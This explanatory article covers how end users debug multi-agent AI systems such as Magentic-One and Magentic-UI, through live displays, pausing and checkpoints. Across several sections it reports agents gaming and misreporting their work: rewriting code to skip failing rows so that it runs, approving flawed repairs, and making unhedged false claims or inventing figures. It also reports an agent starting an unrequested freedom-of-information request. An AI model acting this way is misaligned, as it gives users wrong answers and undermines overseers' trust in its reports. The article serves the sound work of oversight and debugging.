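# Debugging multi-agent AI systems as an end user: seeing what agents do, interrupting them and returning to checkpoints

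## What a multi-agent system is and what debugging one involves

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several AI agents, each with its own role, exchange messages to complete one task for a person. One agent may search the web while another writes code, and usually one of them plans the work and assigns the steps. Debugging such a system means finding out why a run went wrong and changing something so that the next attempt goes better. The person who runs into the problem is often an end user who typed a request, received a wrong answer or a half-finished job, and has never seen the code.

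### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a web page or run a calculation. If someone asks it for a baseball statistic, it can only produce whatever number its training makes likely.

A programmer turns the model into an agent by putting it in a loop and giving it tools. A tool is an ordinary program, such as a web browser or a code runner, that starts when the model's output contains an instruction in an agreed form. The surrounding software sends the model the task and a description of the tools. The model writes an instruction, such as one to open a web page, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit on time or attempts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues,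 2025) describes agents in much the same way, as repeated calls to a language model that has tools.

The model's context is the text that the software passes in at each call, and it is the only memory the model has within a run. The agent as a whole has a broader state, which is everything it would need to carry on from where it is, including its message history, the page open in its browser and any files it has made.

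### The Magentic-One team

Microsoft Research published Magentic-One, a well-documented team of agents, in November 2024. The team has five members, which Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, set out roughly as follows:

- The Orchestrator plans the task, assigns steps to the other agents and tracks progress.
- The Web Surfer operates a web browser. It turns each request into a single action, such as a search, a click, a scroll or a question about the page's text, and sends back a screenshot with a written description of the page.
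- The File Surfer does similar work on local files, through a previewer that can read PDFs, Office documents, images, audio and video but cannot alter them.
- The Coder writes programs, and revises them when it receives error output.
- The Executor runs the Coder's programs and other commands on the computer. (The original paper calls it ComputerTerminal.)

The Executor contains no language model. It runs what it receives and returns the output, so under a strict definition it is a tool. Fourney and colleagues still count it as an agent.

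A single model with every tool would have to choose among dozens of possible actions at each step. Dividing the work among agents narrows each choice. In Magentic-One, the Orchestrator chooses only which agent to call, and that agent then picks from its own short list. Developers can also add or remove an agent without rewriting the others. The drawback is that the Orchestrator has to work through other agents, which Fourney and colleagues compare to technical support over the telephone. The Orchestrator has the goal but cannot touch the web page, so it relays instructions to the Web Surfer and relies on what comes back.

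*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes how messages pass through a central queue in AutoGen, the open-source framework the agent team runs on. AutoGen delivers each message from the queue to one agent or to all of them. The receiving agent may call its model, use a tool, change its own state and send a reply, which joins the queue. Agents also write "thoughts", log entries that no other agent receives. The trace is the record of the run, with the messages, thoughts, tool calls, results and screenshots in order.

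### A question about the 1977 Yankees

One task that Epperson and colleagues gave this team was to find the New York Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 regular season and report how many at-bats he had that season. In baseball, a walk is a free passage to first base after four pitches outside the strike zone. An at-bat is a turn at batting that counts toward the player's batting average. Turns that end in a walk do not count.

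A person can answer from a single table. Stats Crew's *1977 New York Yankees Statistics* lists Roy White with 75 walks and 519 at-bats, so the answer is 519. It is easy to get this wrong, because Reggie Jackson, a much more famous player, had 74 walks and 525 at-bats. The table is sorted by hits, which puts White seventh, and a neighboring column for plate appearances (all turns at batting, walks included) lists 606 for both men. Someone who read the wrong row or column would get 525 or 606, which both look plausible.

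The Yankees question comes from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. According to *GAIA* (2023), its 466 questions are meant to be conceptually simple for people, though sometimes tedious, and hard for AI systems. This one is in Level 1, the easiest of three levels. When Epperson and colleagues wrote, the best system on the public leaderboard averaged around 35% on the test questions. The top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, dated June 3, 2026, now scores 93.36% overall and 97.85% on Level 1, so a current system would very probably answer this question correctly. It is still a convenient example because anyone can check the answer and researchers have gone through a failed run message by message.

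### One round of the loop

Magentic-One runs two nested loops, and the outer one makes the plan. When the Orchestrator receives a request, it fills in a task ledger, a working note that lists four kinds of entry: facts that are given or verified, facts to look up, facts to derive by calculation or reasoning, and educated guesses. For the Yankees question, the team and the year would go under the first heading and the batting figures under the second. The guesses might include a player's name that the model learned in training. Agents can fall back on a guess when they get stuck or run out of time.

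The Orchestrator then uses the ledger and a short description of each team member to write a plan in ordinary language that lists the steps and names an agent for each. Fourney and colleagues treat the plan as a hint that the team doesn't have to follow exactly.

The inner loop carries the plan out. Before every instruction the Orchestrator fills in a second note, the progress ledger, by answering five questions:

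1. Has the team fully satisfied the request?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent receive?

The Orchestrator sends its answer to the fifth question as a message. In one exchange that Epperson and colleagues reproduce, it told the Web Surfer to sort a table on the page the Web Surfer had open. The Web Surfer logged a thought about which low-level action would do this, then clicked on part of the page and reported the click. After receiving the report, the Orchestrator starts again at the first question.

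The Orchestrator adds one to a counter whenever the answers show repetition or a lack of progress. In Fourney and colleagues' experiments, it stayed in the inner loop while the count was two or less. Above two, it left the loop, wrote down what might have gone wrong and what the team had learned, revised the ledger and made a new plan. Each new plan also clears the agents' contexts and states, so they start again with only what the Orchestrator passes on to them. This mechanism helps when a team is visibly stuck, but it helps much less when a team reads the wrong row of a table and moves on, because that looks like progress to the Orchestrator.

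The run ends when the Orchestrator judges the request satisfied or when the team reaches a limit on time or attempts. The Orchestrator then reviews the transcript and gives either a final answer or its best guess. A GAIA answer is only a number or a few words, so a user cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is a guess.

The team sent 71 messages on the Yankees question and returned the wrong number. The raw log is 6,368 words long, about 25 minutes of reading at an ordinary pace, although the answer is in one row of one table. The team also answered another Level 1 question incorrectly, about the birthplaces of US presidents, after 90 messages.

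### Debugging as a loop

Debugging means noticing that something has failed, locating the fault, changing something, and running the system again. In the Yankees case, each step is harder than it sounds.

Whoever runs the benchmark can easily spot a wrong answer, because the benchmark supplies the correct one, 519. A user who asks such a question because they need the answer has nothing to check the result against. They would notice a crash or an error message, but a plausible three-digit number gives them no reason to look further.

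Locating the fault means finding the step, and the agent, that made the run fail. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) writes a run as a sequence of actions $s_1, \dots, s_N$, so the task is to find the $i$ for which $s_i$ is the faulty step. Different faulty steps could produce the same wrong number. The plan may never have called for sorting the table, the Orchestrator's instruction may have been too vague, or the Web Surfer may have clicked the wrong column heading. The Web Surfer may also have sorted the table correctly and then misread the row, or the team may have found nothing useful and used a guess from the ledger.

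The user then makes a change and runs the system again, either from the beginning or from some point partway through. Epperson and colleagues draw the process as a loop because every attempted fix also tests an idea about the fault. If a user adds an instruction to sort the table by walks and read the top row, and the answer becomes 519, the original instruction was probably too loose. If the answer stays wrong, the user has more reason to suspect the way the Web Surfer reads tables. The inference is weaker than with ordinary software because a language model can produce different output from the same input, so the second run might have differed even without the change.

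Programmers already use breakpoints to halt a program at a chosen line and inspect it, stepping to run it one instruction at a time, and live editing to change its data while it is paused. *AgentStepper* (2026) applies all three to agents that write software. Its approach assumes that writing an effective prompt is like choosing an algorithm, and that following an agent's behavior is like following the flow of control and data through a program. Both comparisons are meant for agent developers. End users can also follow an agent's behavior if they have a readable trace, but they usually have no access to its prompts.

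### What an end user can change, and what only a developer can

The end user can always correct the system by rewording the request, for example to "the 1977 Yankee with the most walks, from a table sorted by walks", but that means starting again. Some products let the user do more. Magentic-UI, an interface for end users that Microsoft Research built on an adapted version of the Magentic-One team, lets the user edit the plan before work starts, pause the run, send a message during it, and accept or reject certain actions before an agent takes them. The user can also take over the agents' browser, for example to sort the table by hand.

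The end user cannot change other parts of the system. The developer writes each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that its model receives with every task, and the description that the Orchestrator uses to choose among agents. The developer also builds the tools and writes the code that connects everything. For example, the Web Surfer in Magentic-One performs one browser action per request, however the user words the task. Mozannar and colleagues had to change its code so that it could perform several per request in Magentic-UI.

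The division between end users and developers varies by product. Magentic-UI's settings let users swap the underlying language model and connect outside tools, which in other systems is developers' work. Developers also use these products themselves, with knowledge that most users lack. If the Yankees error is traced to a bad prompt, a developer can rewrite the prompt for every future run, while an end user can fix the current run, word the next request differently or, where the product allows it, save a corrected plan for reuse.

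Three proposed features would let end users do more of the debugging. The first is a live view of the plan, steps and actions, so that a person can catch the Web Surfer reading an unsorted table before a wrong number reaches the answer. The second is checkpoints, saved copies of the system's state from which a run can continue, so that a mistake at message 40 does not force the user to redo the first 39. The third lets the user pause the agents, give feedback and resume without ending the run. This is part of what *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* calls steerability, an agent's ability to expose and respond to human control signals throughout a task. Working versions of all three exist, but they are seldom combined. *DoVer* (2025) points to AGDebugger, a tool for developers by Epperson and colleagues, for rewinding, editing and re-running, and to the agent framework LangGraph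 for checkpoints, interrupts and branches. Programs that display a run often provide no way to steer it, according to *AgentGUI* (2026), and interfaces that do allow steering often work only with the agent software they were built for.

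## Why retrieval, self-repair and several agents make failures hard to trace

Agents can reach a wrong answer without producing an error message. Faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish with no hard error signal, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for such systems. *Fail Loudly* (2026) calls such plausible but incorrect outputs silent errors. Because nothing interrupts the program, later computations use the wrong result.

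Retrieval, self-repair and handoffs make silent errors harder to trace. Retrieval means fetching documents, web pages or records and adding them to what a model reads. In self-repair, a system tries to fix an error it has detected, for example by rewriting code that failed to run. A handoff is a message in which one agent passes work or results to another.

This invented example involves retrieval, self-repair and several agents. A user asks for the average price of an adult ticket at a city's eight public pools, and the correct answer is $5.75. The Web Surfer finds a page on the city's website that was last updated two years ago. The page has old prices for six pools, which average $4.50. For the other two, which were under renovation at the time, it has only "see notice". The Web Surfer copies all eight rows into a table. The Coder writes a program to average the price column, but the program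 stops with an error because it can't turn "see notice" into a number. The Coder then rewrites the program to skip any row without a number. The new version runs, and the Orchestrator tells the user that the average is $4.50.

If the user discovers the skipped rows and asks the team to look up the two missing prices, which are now $8 each, the average becomes $5.38. That figure covers all eight pools and looks more trustworthy than the first, but it is still wrong because six of the prices are two years old.

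### Retrieval

Retrieved text goes into the model's context alongside the user's request and the results of earlier steps. Unless the software attaches a source and a date to each item, an old price looks the same as a current one. In the pool example, the table left out the date of the last update, which was at the bottom of the web page, so the Coder had no sign that the prices might be out of date.

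*SilentProbe* (2026) measured a related problem in online data services, which can return an empty result when an error message would be more useful. In several traces, an agent had to filter records by category but had never seen the list of names the service accepts, so it guessed. It tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", and got zero rows each time. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended on an empty result. The agents retried with a different value in 11 of those 94 and never recovered any data.

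Most of the answers included some hedging, but 28% of the silent failures led to an unhedged false claim that there was nothing to find, and another 12% led to an invented figure. A user who sees only the answer can't tell whether a zero is real or the result of a misspelled category.

Retrieval is still worth using because it prevents many errors. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared teams of agents with and without it on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. The remaining errors may begin in a source outside the system, so a user who reads only the agents' reasoning may find nothing wrong with it.

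### Self-repair

The Coder in Magentic-UI has a typical repair loop. According to Mozannar and colleagues, the software automatically runs the Coder's program and feeds the output back to the model. If the run ends with an explicit error code, the Coder can rewrite the program until the errors are gone, up to three times.

The loop therefore tests whether the program runs. A rewrite can pass that test by fixing the cause of the error or by removing the line that exposed it, and the software can't distinguish the two. In the pool example, the first error message was the best clue because it pointed to the row with no price. After the rewrite, that message is hard to find in the log, and a successful run follows it.

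*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) reports results for self-repair on tasks that use data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. In 20 of the 90 task attempts in one condition, agents used diagnostic information to repair a failed program. All 20 repaired programs ran, but only 14 gave exactly the right answer. The other six no longer showed an error message but were still wrong. In another condition, agents tried again without the diagnostics, and 10 of 15 retries gave the right answer (67%, against 70% for the diagnosed repairs). These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from diagnosis. Even in the best of the study's four conditions, about one in five programs that ran gave a wrong answer.

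A repair can also change the question the agent is answering. In one *SilentProbe* trace, an agent kept getting empty results for the category "engineering" and then dropped the category filter. The service returned a count of 42,619,384 unfiltered rows. The query now returned data, but the data no longer matched the request.

A self-repair loop that waits for an error code doesn't start when a program produces a wrong result without failing. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task that used three files of hourly space-weather measurements. The files had no header row, so the standard loading command took the first row of data as column names. When the program merged the files, it produced a valid table about 260 times too long, without an error message. A monitor with a simple rule about row growth caught the problem.

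The original mistake may also come before the faulty line of code. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026) examined 95 cases in which agents tried to repair security flaws in software but silently left it vulnerable. In 73 of them, the vulnerable code was already in the file that the agents received. The agents introduced it themselves in 19, and in 14 of those 19 the problem began before they wrote the vulnerable code, for example with a security requirement that they never addressed. Someone who inspected only the faulty line would see where the flaw entered the program but miss the decision that led to it. In one case, a reviewer agent approved a repair and reported no remaining issues, although an unsafe setting was still in place.

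### Handoffs between agents

A message between agents usually summarizes the sender's work. The Orchestrator in the pool example might receive only "the average adult price is $4.50". It would then have no reason to ask about skipped rows, and its progress ledger would show the request as satisfied. In one case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), later agents in a sequence likewise committed to a confident probability without checking whether the evidence passed to them had any substance.

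In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) searched more than 2,500 recorded runs with recent models for cases in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim, and found none. Agents did sometimes redo calculations. One lead agent accepted website text that another agent had quoted, without opening any of the sites, and wrote in its report, "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions".

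Information also got lost as work moved between agents. When agents delegated subtasks, they dropped or changed the original constraints, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. Final reports listed documents as "not provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked for them. In other runs, an agent wrongly reported that it had no access to a resource, and the other agents believed it and stopped trying.

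These agents acted for different people or organizations and kept their files private, so handoffs were harder than in a team like Magentic-One, which serves one user. Shekkizhar and colleagues also report only which failures occur, not how often. Still, the lack of checking also appeared in the cooperative scenarios, where no agent had a reason to mislead another.

### How errors accumulate over a run

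A long run offers many chances for something to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. The failed Yankees run had 71 messages. Treating each message as a step that is 99% reliable gives

$$0.99^{71} \approx 0.49,$$

so a run of that length would be free of errors only about half the time. For the 90-message run on presidents' birthplaces, the figure is about 40%. To get through 71 steps cleanly in nine runs out of ten, each step would need to be about 99.85% reliable.

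This calculation is only a rough guide. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 49%. It could be higher because errors cluster. If a website is down, every step that needs it fails in the same run, while other runs are unaffected. In the extreme case, one run in a hundred fails at every step and the other 99 have no errors, so 99% of runs are clean even though each step is still only 99% reliable.

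The reliability of a step depends on what comes before it. A step may be 99% reliable with a short context and correct input, but less reliable later in a run, when the context is longer. Epperson and colleagues list losing track of important information in long contexts among the known weaknesses of language models.

When one agent checks another, it is especially risky to assume that their mistakes are independent. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and a second agent misses one error in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.1% of steps would contain an undetected error. But if both agents run on the same model and misread the same table in the same way, the check may catch almost nothing. Pitre and colleagues found that teams built from a single model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more recovery failures, which they suggest are due to shared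 blind spots.

The formula also counts a run as failed after a single error, when later steps may in fact correct it. If $e$ is the chance of an error at each step and $r$ is the chance that the team corrects it in time, a rough estimate of success is

$$(1 - e(1 - r))^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 71$, correcting half of the errors raises the estimate from 49% to 70%, and correcting nine in ten raises it to 93%. Recovery matters in practice, since Pitre and colleagues examined 500 successful debates between agents and found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

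### Counts of what goes wrong

The usual starting point for classifying these failures is Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They studied seven multi-agent frameworks with the help of six expert annotators, who read traces and developed the categories from what they saw. The annotators refined the definitions until they applied them consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.) The result is a list of 14 failure modes in three categories. A language model then helped to apply the list to a larger collection of 1,642 traces, with these results:

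| Category | Share of recorded failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44% | repeating finished steps, departing from the task's requirements, not recognizing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | about 32% | acting against one's own stated reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Task verification | about 24% | checking too little, checking wrongly, stopping too early |

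Assigning an agent to check the work did not solve the verification problem, because the checks were often superficial. In one example, the checking agent confirmed that a chess program compiled but did not test whether it followed the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues also warn that similar symptoms can have different causes. If an agent lacks a fact it needs, it may have ignored the message containing that fact, another agent may have withheld it, or the fact may have dropped out of the conversation history. Each cause needs a different fix.

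The percentages describe the frameworks and models of 2025, and newer systems may fail in different proportions. More recently, Pitre and colleagues analyzed 3,211 failed runs in which agents debated a question over several rounds. They could give a run more than one label, so their percentages overlap. Agents failed to correct or recover from a mistake in 94.9% of the runs and had trouble reaching a consensus or decision in 83.4%.

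The comparison with successful debates is more useful for debugging. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. The largest difference was in "persistent wrong framing", where the agents stick with a mistaken reading of the question. It appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. A user who searches a trace for the first mistake may therefore find one that did no lasting harm. The point where the agents missed a chance to correct themselves can matter more.

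These debates used open models, some quite small, and the study leaves out software development by agents and tool-heavy tasks like those in GAIA. So it can't show whether the proportions in the 2025 taxonomy have changed for products that browse and write code.

### Nobody checks the whole

Dividing the work can also leave nobody responsible for the combined result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team that ran on the same model. The team's project manager split the task into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message each other.

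In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to aim for catching at least 95% of cases and spending at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose a balance. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

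Srinivasan and colleagues then had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, seen that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents did. Agents that noticed a problem sometimes assigned it to someone else, argued that it didn't need fixing, or carried on without comment. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of human bystanders who each leave an emergency to the others. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The behaviors weren't randomly assigned, so the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap.

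More communication did not reliably help. A group chat improved results with some models, but reviewing each coder's part did not help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, who was a coder responsible for the whole program and able to change any file.

The evidence from a second task is weaker. When agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, teams again scored 3 to 17 points lower, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only about 16% of the average difference, which was not a statistically significant result. All the models were Anthropic's, and both tasks measured how agents chose between competing goals rather than whether they got facts wrong.

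The sepsis result suggests that a failure may not come from any single step. Every coder may have completed the assigned part correctly while nobody ran the parts together. No message in the trace would then look obviously wrong, and the user would have to notice that a test was missing.

### Why ordinary debugging habits fall short

Programmers usually start debugging by reproducing the failure. With agents, the same request can lead to a different run, so the failure may not happen again.

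Programmers also rely on types, which are labels for kinds of data. If one part of a program passes text to another part that requires a number, the computer can reject it immediately, as happened with "see notice". AutoGen, the framework beneath Magentic-One, gives its messages types, but the instruction inside a message is ordinary prose, which software can't check in the same way. "Get the ticket prices" and "get this year's adult ticket prices for all eight pools" are both valid text. The first may lead to the wrong table without causing a type error.

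A change to one agent can also cause trouble in another. In the pool example, a developer might respond to the original error by telling the Web Surfer to return only rows with a numeric price. The Coder's program would then run without an error the first time, but the two renovated pools would still be missing, now because of an earlier step that leaves less evidence.

Epperson and colleagues asked five Microsoft developers about their experience of such problems in one-hour interviews. All five had used AutoGen. Two were core contributors to it, and the other three had built prototypes with it. The developers described three main difficulties:

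- **Reading long conversations.** A single task could produce 50 to 100 or more text-heavy messages. The developers saved everything to one text file and read it after the run. Some messages, such as the output of a program that an agent had written, were hard to interpret even on their own.
- **Lack of control during a run.** Agents often made a reasonable plan and carried out the first few steps correctly, then got stuck on one step that threw off the rest. The developers wanted to stop the agents there, return to the last good point and try again. One of them compared the problem to debugging a distributed system, in which many computers work at once, and wanted to record and replay messages one at a time.
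- **Slow testing of changes.** Four of the five raised this. After changing a prompt, a tool or the makeup of the team, they had to restart from the beginning and wait for the run to reach the point of failure. Because the same error didn't always return, they needed several runs before they could trust a fix.

All five experts ran into these difficulties even though they had access to the code and the full log. But they came from one company and used the same framework, so their experience can't show how common the difficulties are.

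### When separate agents make a fault easier to find

Using several agents can also make debugging easier. Single agents make silent errors too, and one that browses, writes code and repairs it in one long run can make every mistake in the pool example. With separate agents, the trace at least has natural places to stop and compare. AutoGen records the sender and recipient of each message, so a reader can see what one agent asked for and what another returned. People who studied the failed Yankees log for Epperson and colleagues distinguished the Web Surfer's misreading of the table from the Orchestrator's failure to ask for the table to be sorted.

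Narrow roles make these comparisons simpler. The page in the pool example lists eight pools, the Web Surfer's table has eight rows, and the average uses six prices. A user can therefore tell by counting, without reading code, that the loss happened in the Coder's part of the work. The row-growth rule that caught the oversized table of space-weather data relies on a similar comparison.

Separate contexts can also help a user rule out some explanations. In the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues built, agents did not share their reasoning or chat history and exchanged information only through messages and shared files. If the date of the pool page appears in neither, the Coder can't have ignored it, and the user can check the Web Surfer next.

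These advantages shrink as the record grows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* that even language models tend to become less accurate at locating the faulty step as traces get longer. The advantages also depend on the messages containing the right details. If the Coder passes on the average without the number of pools used to calculate it, the user has to open the program to learn that two are missing.

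## Showing the user what the agents are doing

In the pool example, someone watching a live display could have stopped the run when the Coder's second program skipped two rows. But the full record of even a short task can grow faster than a person can read it, so designers have to choose what to show.

### What a display can show

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists five things an agent needs to convey to its user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has had, and whether it achieved the goal. The list is based on the researchers' experience of building agents and on earlier literature, so it is a considered opinion rather than a finding about users. A live display mainly covers upcoming actions, current actions and side effects.

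Even when an agent's plan is good, users need to watch what it does, because some problems appear only once it starts work. In one example, an agent buying supplies for a business sensibly plans to compare prices at several stores, but the cheapest store turns out not to ship until next month. In another, an agent can't find some data on a website and starts to file a freedom-of-information request, a formal demand for government records.

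Six kinds of information can appear in a live display, and each answers a different question:

| On the screen | Question it helps to answer | What the user can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, with the current step marked | What will the agents do, and how far along are they? | Whether a finished step went well |
| The name of the acting agent | Whose work am I looking at? | What that agent received from the others |
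| Tool calls with their inputs | What exactly did the agent do? | Why it did so, and whether the action worked |
| The live browser or open files | What is the agent looking at? | Anything off the screen, such as a running program |
| The agent's stated reasons | Why did it choose this action? | Any mismatch between the reasons and the action |
| Changes to files, accounts or orders | What is different now? | Changes that the software doesn't track |

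In the pool example, the plan would look fine, because the agents found prices and then averaged them. The browser view would show the date of the last update only if the Web Surfer scrolled to the bottom of the page. The Coder's program would contain the instruction to skip rows, but only a user who reads code would notice it. A list of outside changes would be empty.

Many products already show some of this. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) treats visible thoughts, plans and actions as a distinct design pattern. For *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 agents that operate websites or apps, then interviewed eight practitioners. Their list of design choices also includes previewing the agent's next action and keeping past actions on the screen so that the user can look back.

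### Magentic-UI's display

The version of Magentic-UI that Mozannar and colleagues describe divides the screen into three parts. The left lists the user's tasks, the middle has written updates from the agents and a box for sending them messages, and the right shows the browser that the Web Surfer controls.

Before the agents start, the user sees the plan in an editor. Each step has a title, a few details and the name of the agent assigned to it. In one example, the Web Surfer searches for recent papers on a topic, and the Coder then turns the results into a spreadsheet file. The user can rewrite the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and work begins only when the user accepts the plan. The designers considered writing plans as computer programs, which would be more flexible, but chose ordinary sentences because users can read and edit them.

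During a run, a progress bar shows how many steps of the plan the agents have finished. Before each new instruction, the Orchestrator assesses whether the current step is complete, and if it is, the software raises the step number by one. The bar therefore reflects a language model's assessment of the work. It is also coarse, because the median plan had only two steps in tests on three of four benchmarks. For a plan that short, the bar would have only one position between empty and full.

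Each step also has a banner that contains all the actions the agents took for it. When the step is complete, the banner collapses to keep the view readable. But if the Orchestrator wrongly marks a step as complete, this hides the faulty actions just when the user most needs to see them. The user can reopen the banner but has no particular reason to do so.

According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, the interface's browser view shows each action, such as a click or a search query, just before it happens, and what the agent observed on the page.

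Users can run several tasks at once, and each task in the left panel has a status marker. A red dot means the task needs input, a check mark means it is finished and a circular arrow means it is in progress, according to a copy of the project's description at Ecosyste.ms.

Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 people to use the interface for an hour. None had used it before, but 10 had recently used a research agent and six had used an agent that operates a computer. They ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money.

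Participants generally found the interface easy to use, giving it an average score of 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Their main complaint, which eight of them raised, was that it was slow. Three also found the agents' reasoning too wordy, and five had similar trouble with the plans. Many preferred pictures to text, and several wanted screenshots with the relevant part of the page marked. One participant liked being able to see when an agent was starting to repeat itself, which a text-only agent wouldn't have made clear.

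Most participants understood the red dot, though two found its design confusing. Four found it easy to work out what had happened while they were away from a task, helped by the summaries, while two struggled. Two participants suggested adding a short summary of the current state of every task.

Seeing what the agent was doing didn't always lead users to correct it. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site but decided to trust the result anyway. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that visibility alone does not ensure effective oversight. It proposes comparing what the agent does with what the user expects and pointing out the differences. For the aquarium task, the display could flag any price that didn't come from the aquarium's own website.

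### XAGEN's flowchart and automatic judge

A list of updates shows the order of events but not how the agents depend on each other. In *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) present a tool that draws the agents, tasks and tools as a flowchart. They designed it after interviewing 12 people at one multinational company: seven developers, an engineering manager, two research scientists and two specialists in other fields who knew little about AI.

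All 12 participants described current tools as hard to learn. One guessed that a newcomer would need a week to get started, and said that agents keep going even when their output is plainly wrong. Another ran about four servers and looked for errors by checking each one's text window, which would be impossible with 50 agents. Several wanted to see which agent was asking and which was answering, and to click on an agent to see its inputs and outputs.

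XAGEN works with CrewAI, a framework for building multi-agent systems. It draws its chart from the system's configuration files. During a run, a program searches the text log for known patterns and lights up each box when the log shows activity for that box. The user can open a box to see its instructions, tool calls and stated reasons, and can replay earlier runs.

When an agent finishes a task, a separate language model judges the output. The judge receives the task description, the expected output, any comments people left on earlier attempts, and the agent's output. It replies "yes", "no" or "unsure" with a short reason, and the software scores these as 1, 0 and 0.5. A ring around the box shows the average score over past runs.

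This design points the user to a particular agent, but it has two weaknesses. First, the ring shows an average, so an agent with a good history can have a nearly full ring just after a failure. The user has to open the details to see the latest score. Second, the judge reads only the agent's answer, not the actions behind it. In the pool example, it could easily approve an average of $4.50, because the answer doesn't show that two pools are missing.

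Users can comment on an output, and the judge takes their comments into account. They can also edit the agents' instructions in the same window and run the system again. Most end users of a finished product could not do this, so XAGEN suits people who help build a system, including those who don't program.

Wang and colleagues tested the tool with eight people from the same company, whose experience of developing AI systems varied widely. Each participant used XAGEN in one session and, for comparison, the raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial dashboard for developers, in another. Participants had to improve two systems, one that designed web pages and one that wrote a summary of academic research. The researchers had set up both systems to produce poor results, such as a web page without styling or a table listing only authors, years and links.

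Participants rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best. Three said the judge helped them find the responsible agent, and some copied its reasons into their new instructions. The comment feature got the lowest ratings, partly because the 20-minute sessions left little time for repeated attempts. Several participants still found the outputs too dense.

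Wang and colleagues conclude from participants' own reports that XAGEN helped users locate failures more easily. They did not measure how quickly people found errors or whether their corrections were right, but they plan to measure both in future work. They also tested all the features together, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the flowchart would help without the judge.

*AgentGUI* reports a timed comparison, also with eight participants, who looked up facts about recorded runs in AgentGUI and in an existing dashboard with the same categories of information. With AgentGUI, they were 59 seconds faster on questions about where time was spent and 74 seconds faster on questions about the files produced. They were also faster on debugging questions, but that difference was not statistically significant. Layout alone can therefore help users look up facts faster, though looking up facts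 is easier than recognizing that something is wrong.

### Keeping up with a fast agent

People can miss important actions even when they are watching closely. Liang and colleagues gave 14 employees of one technology company a tool called AgentUXlab, which lets people design an agent's behavior and display without writing code. The participants included software engineers, managers and a designer, and only two had used such agents before. Each spent half an hour designing an agent to order from a coffee chain's website and testing it with a real account.

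AgentUXlab shows the web page on one side and a chat panel on the other. Designers can choose whether the chat includes the name of each action, a description of it or the agent's reasoning. They can also turn on a preview. For five seconds before the agent acts, the preview highlights the part of the page that the agent will use next.

Half of the participants had trouble following the page and the chat at the same time. Seven missed quick actions, such as adding an item to the cart, and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. One of them expected one item at checkout and found four. Another had turned off the previews and didn't notice that the agent had added four croissants. Seven also lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped, had hit an error or was waiting for them.

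Seven participants coped by pausing the agent so that they could read at their own speed, and one by ignoring the chat and watching only the page. Only one participant used the pause and resume buttons as intended, to guide the agent toward better actions. Liang and colleagues suggest adding ways to slow an agent down, replay its actions and make notes on its history.

More technical detail did not always help. AgentUXlab's debugging view shows the agent's full input, including the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its buttons and other elements, which screen readers also use. Six participants found this information hard to interpret. One mistook the outline for the agent's reasoning and then misdescribed what the agent had done.

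The study was small and short, and Liang and colleagues present its results as hypotheses to test. The participants were also learning an unfamiliar tool while they watched, but they had designed the agents themselves and were concentrating on them, advantages an ordinary customer wouldn't have.

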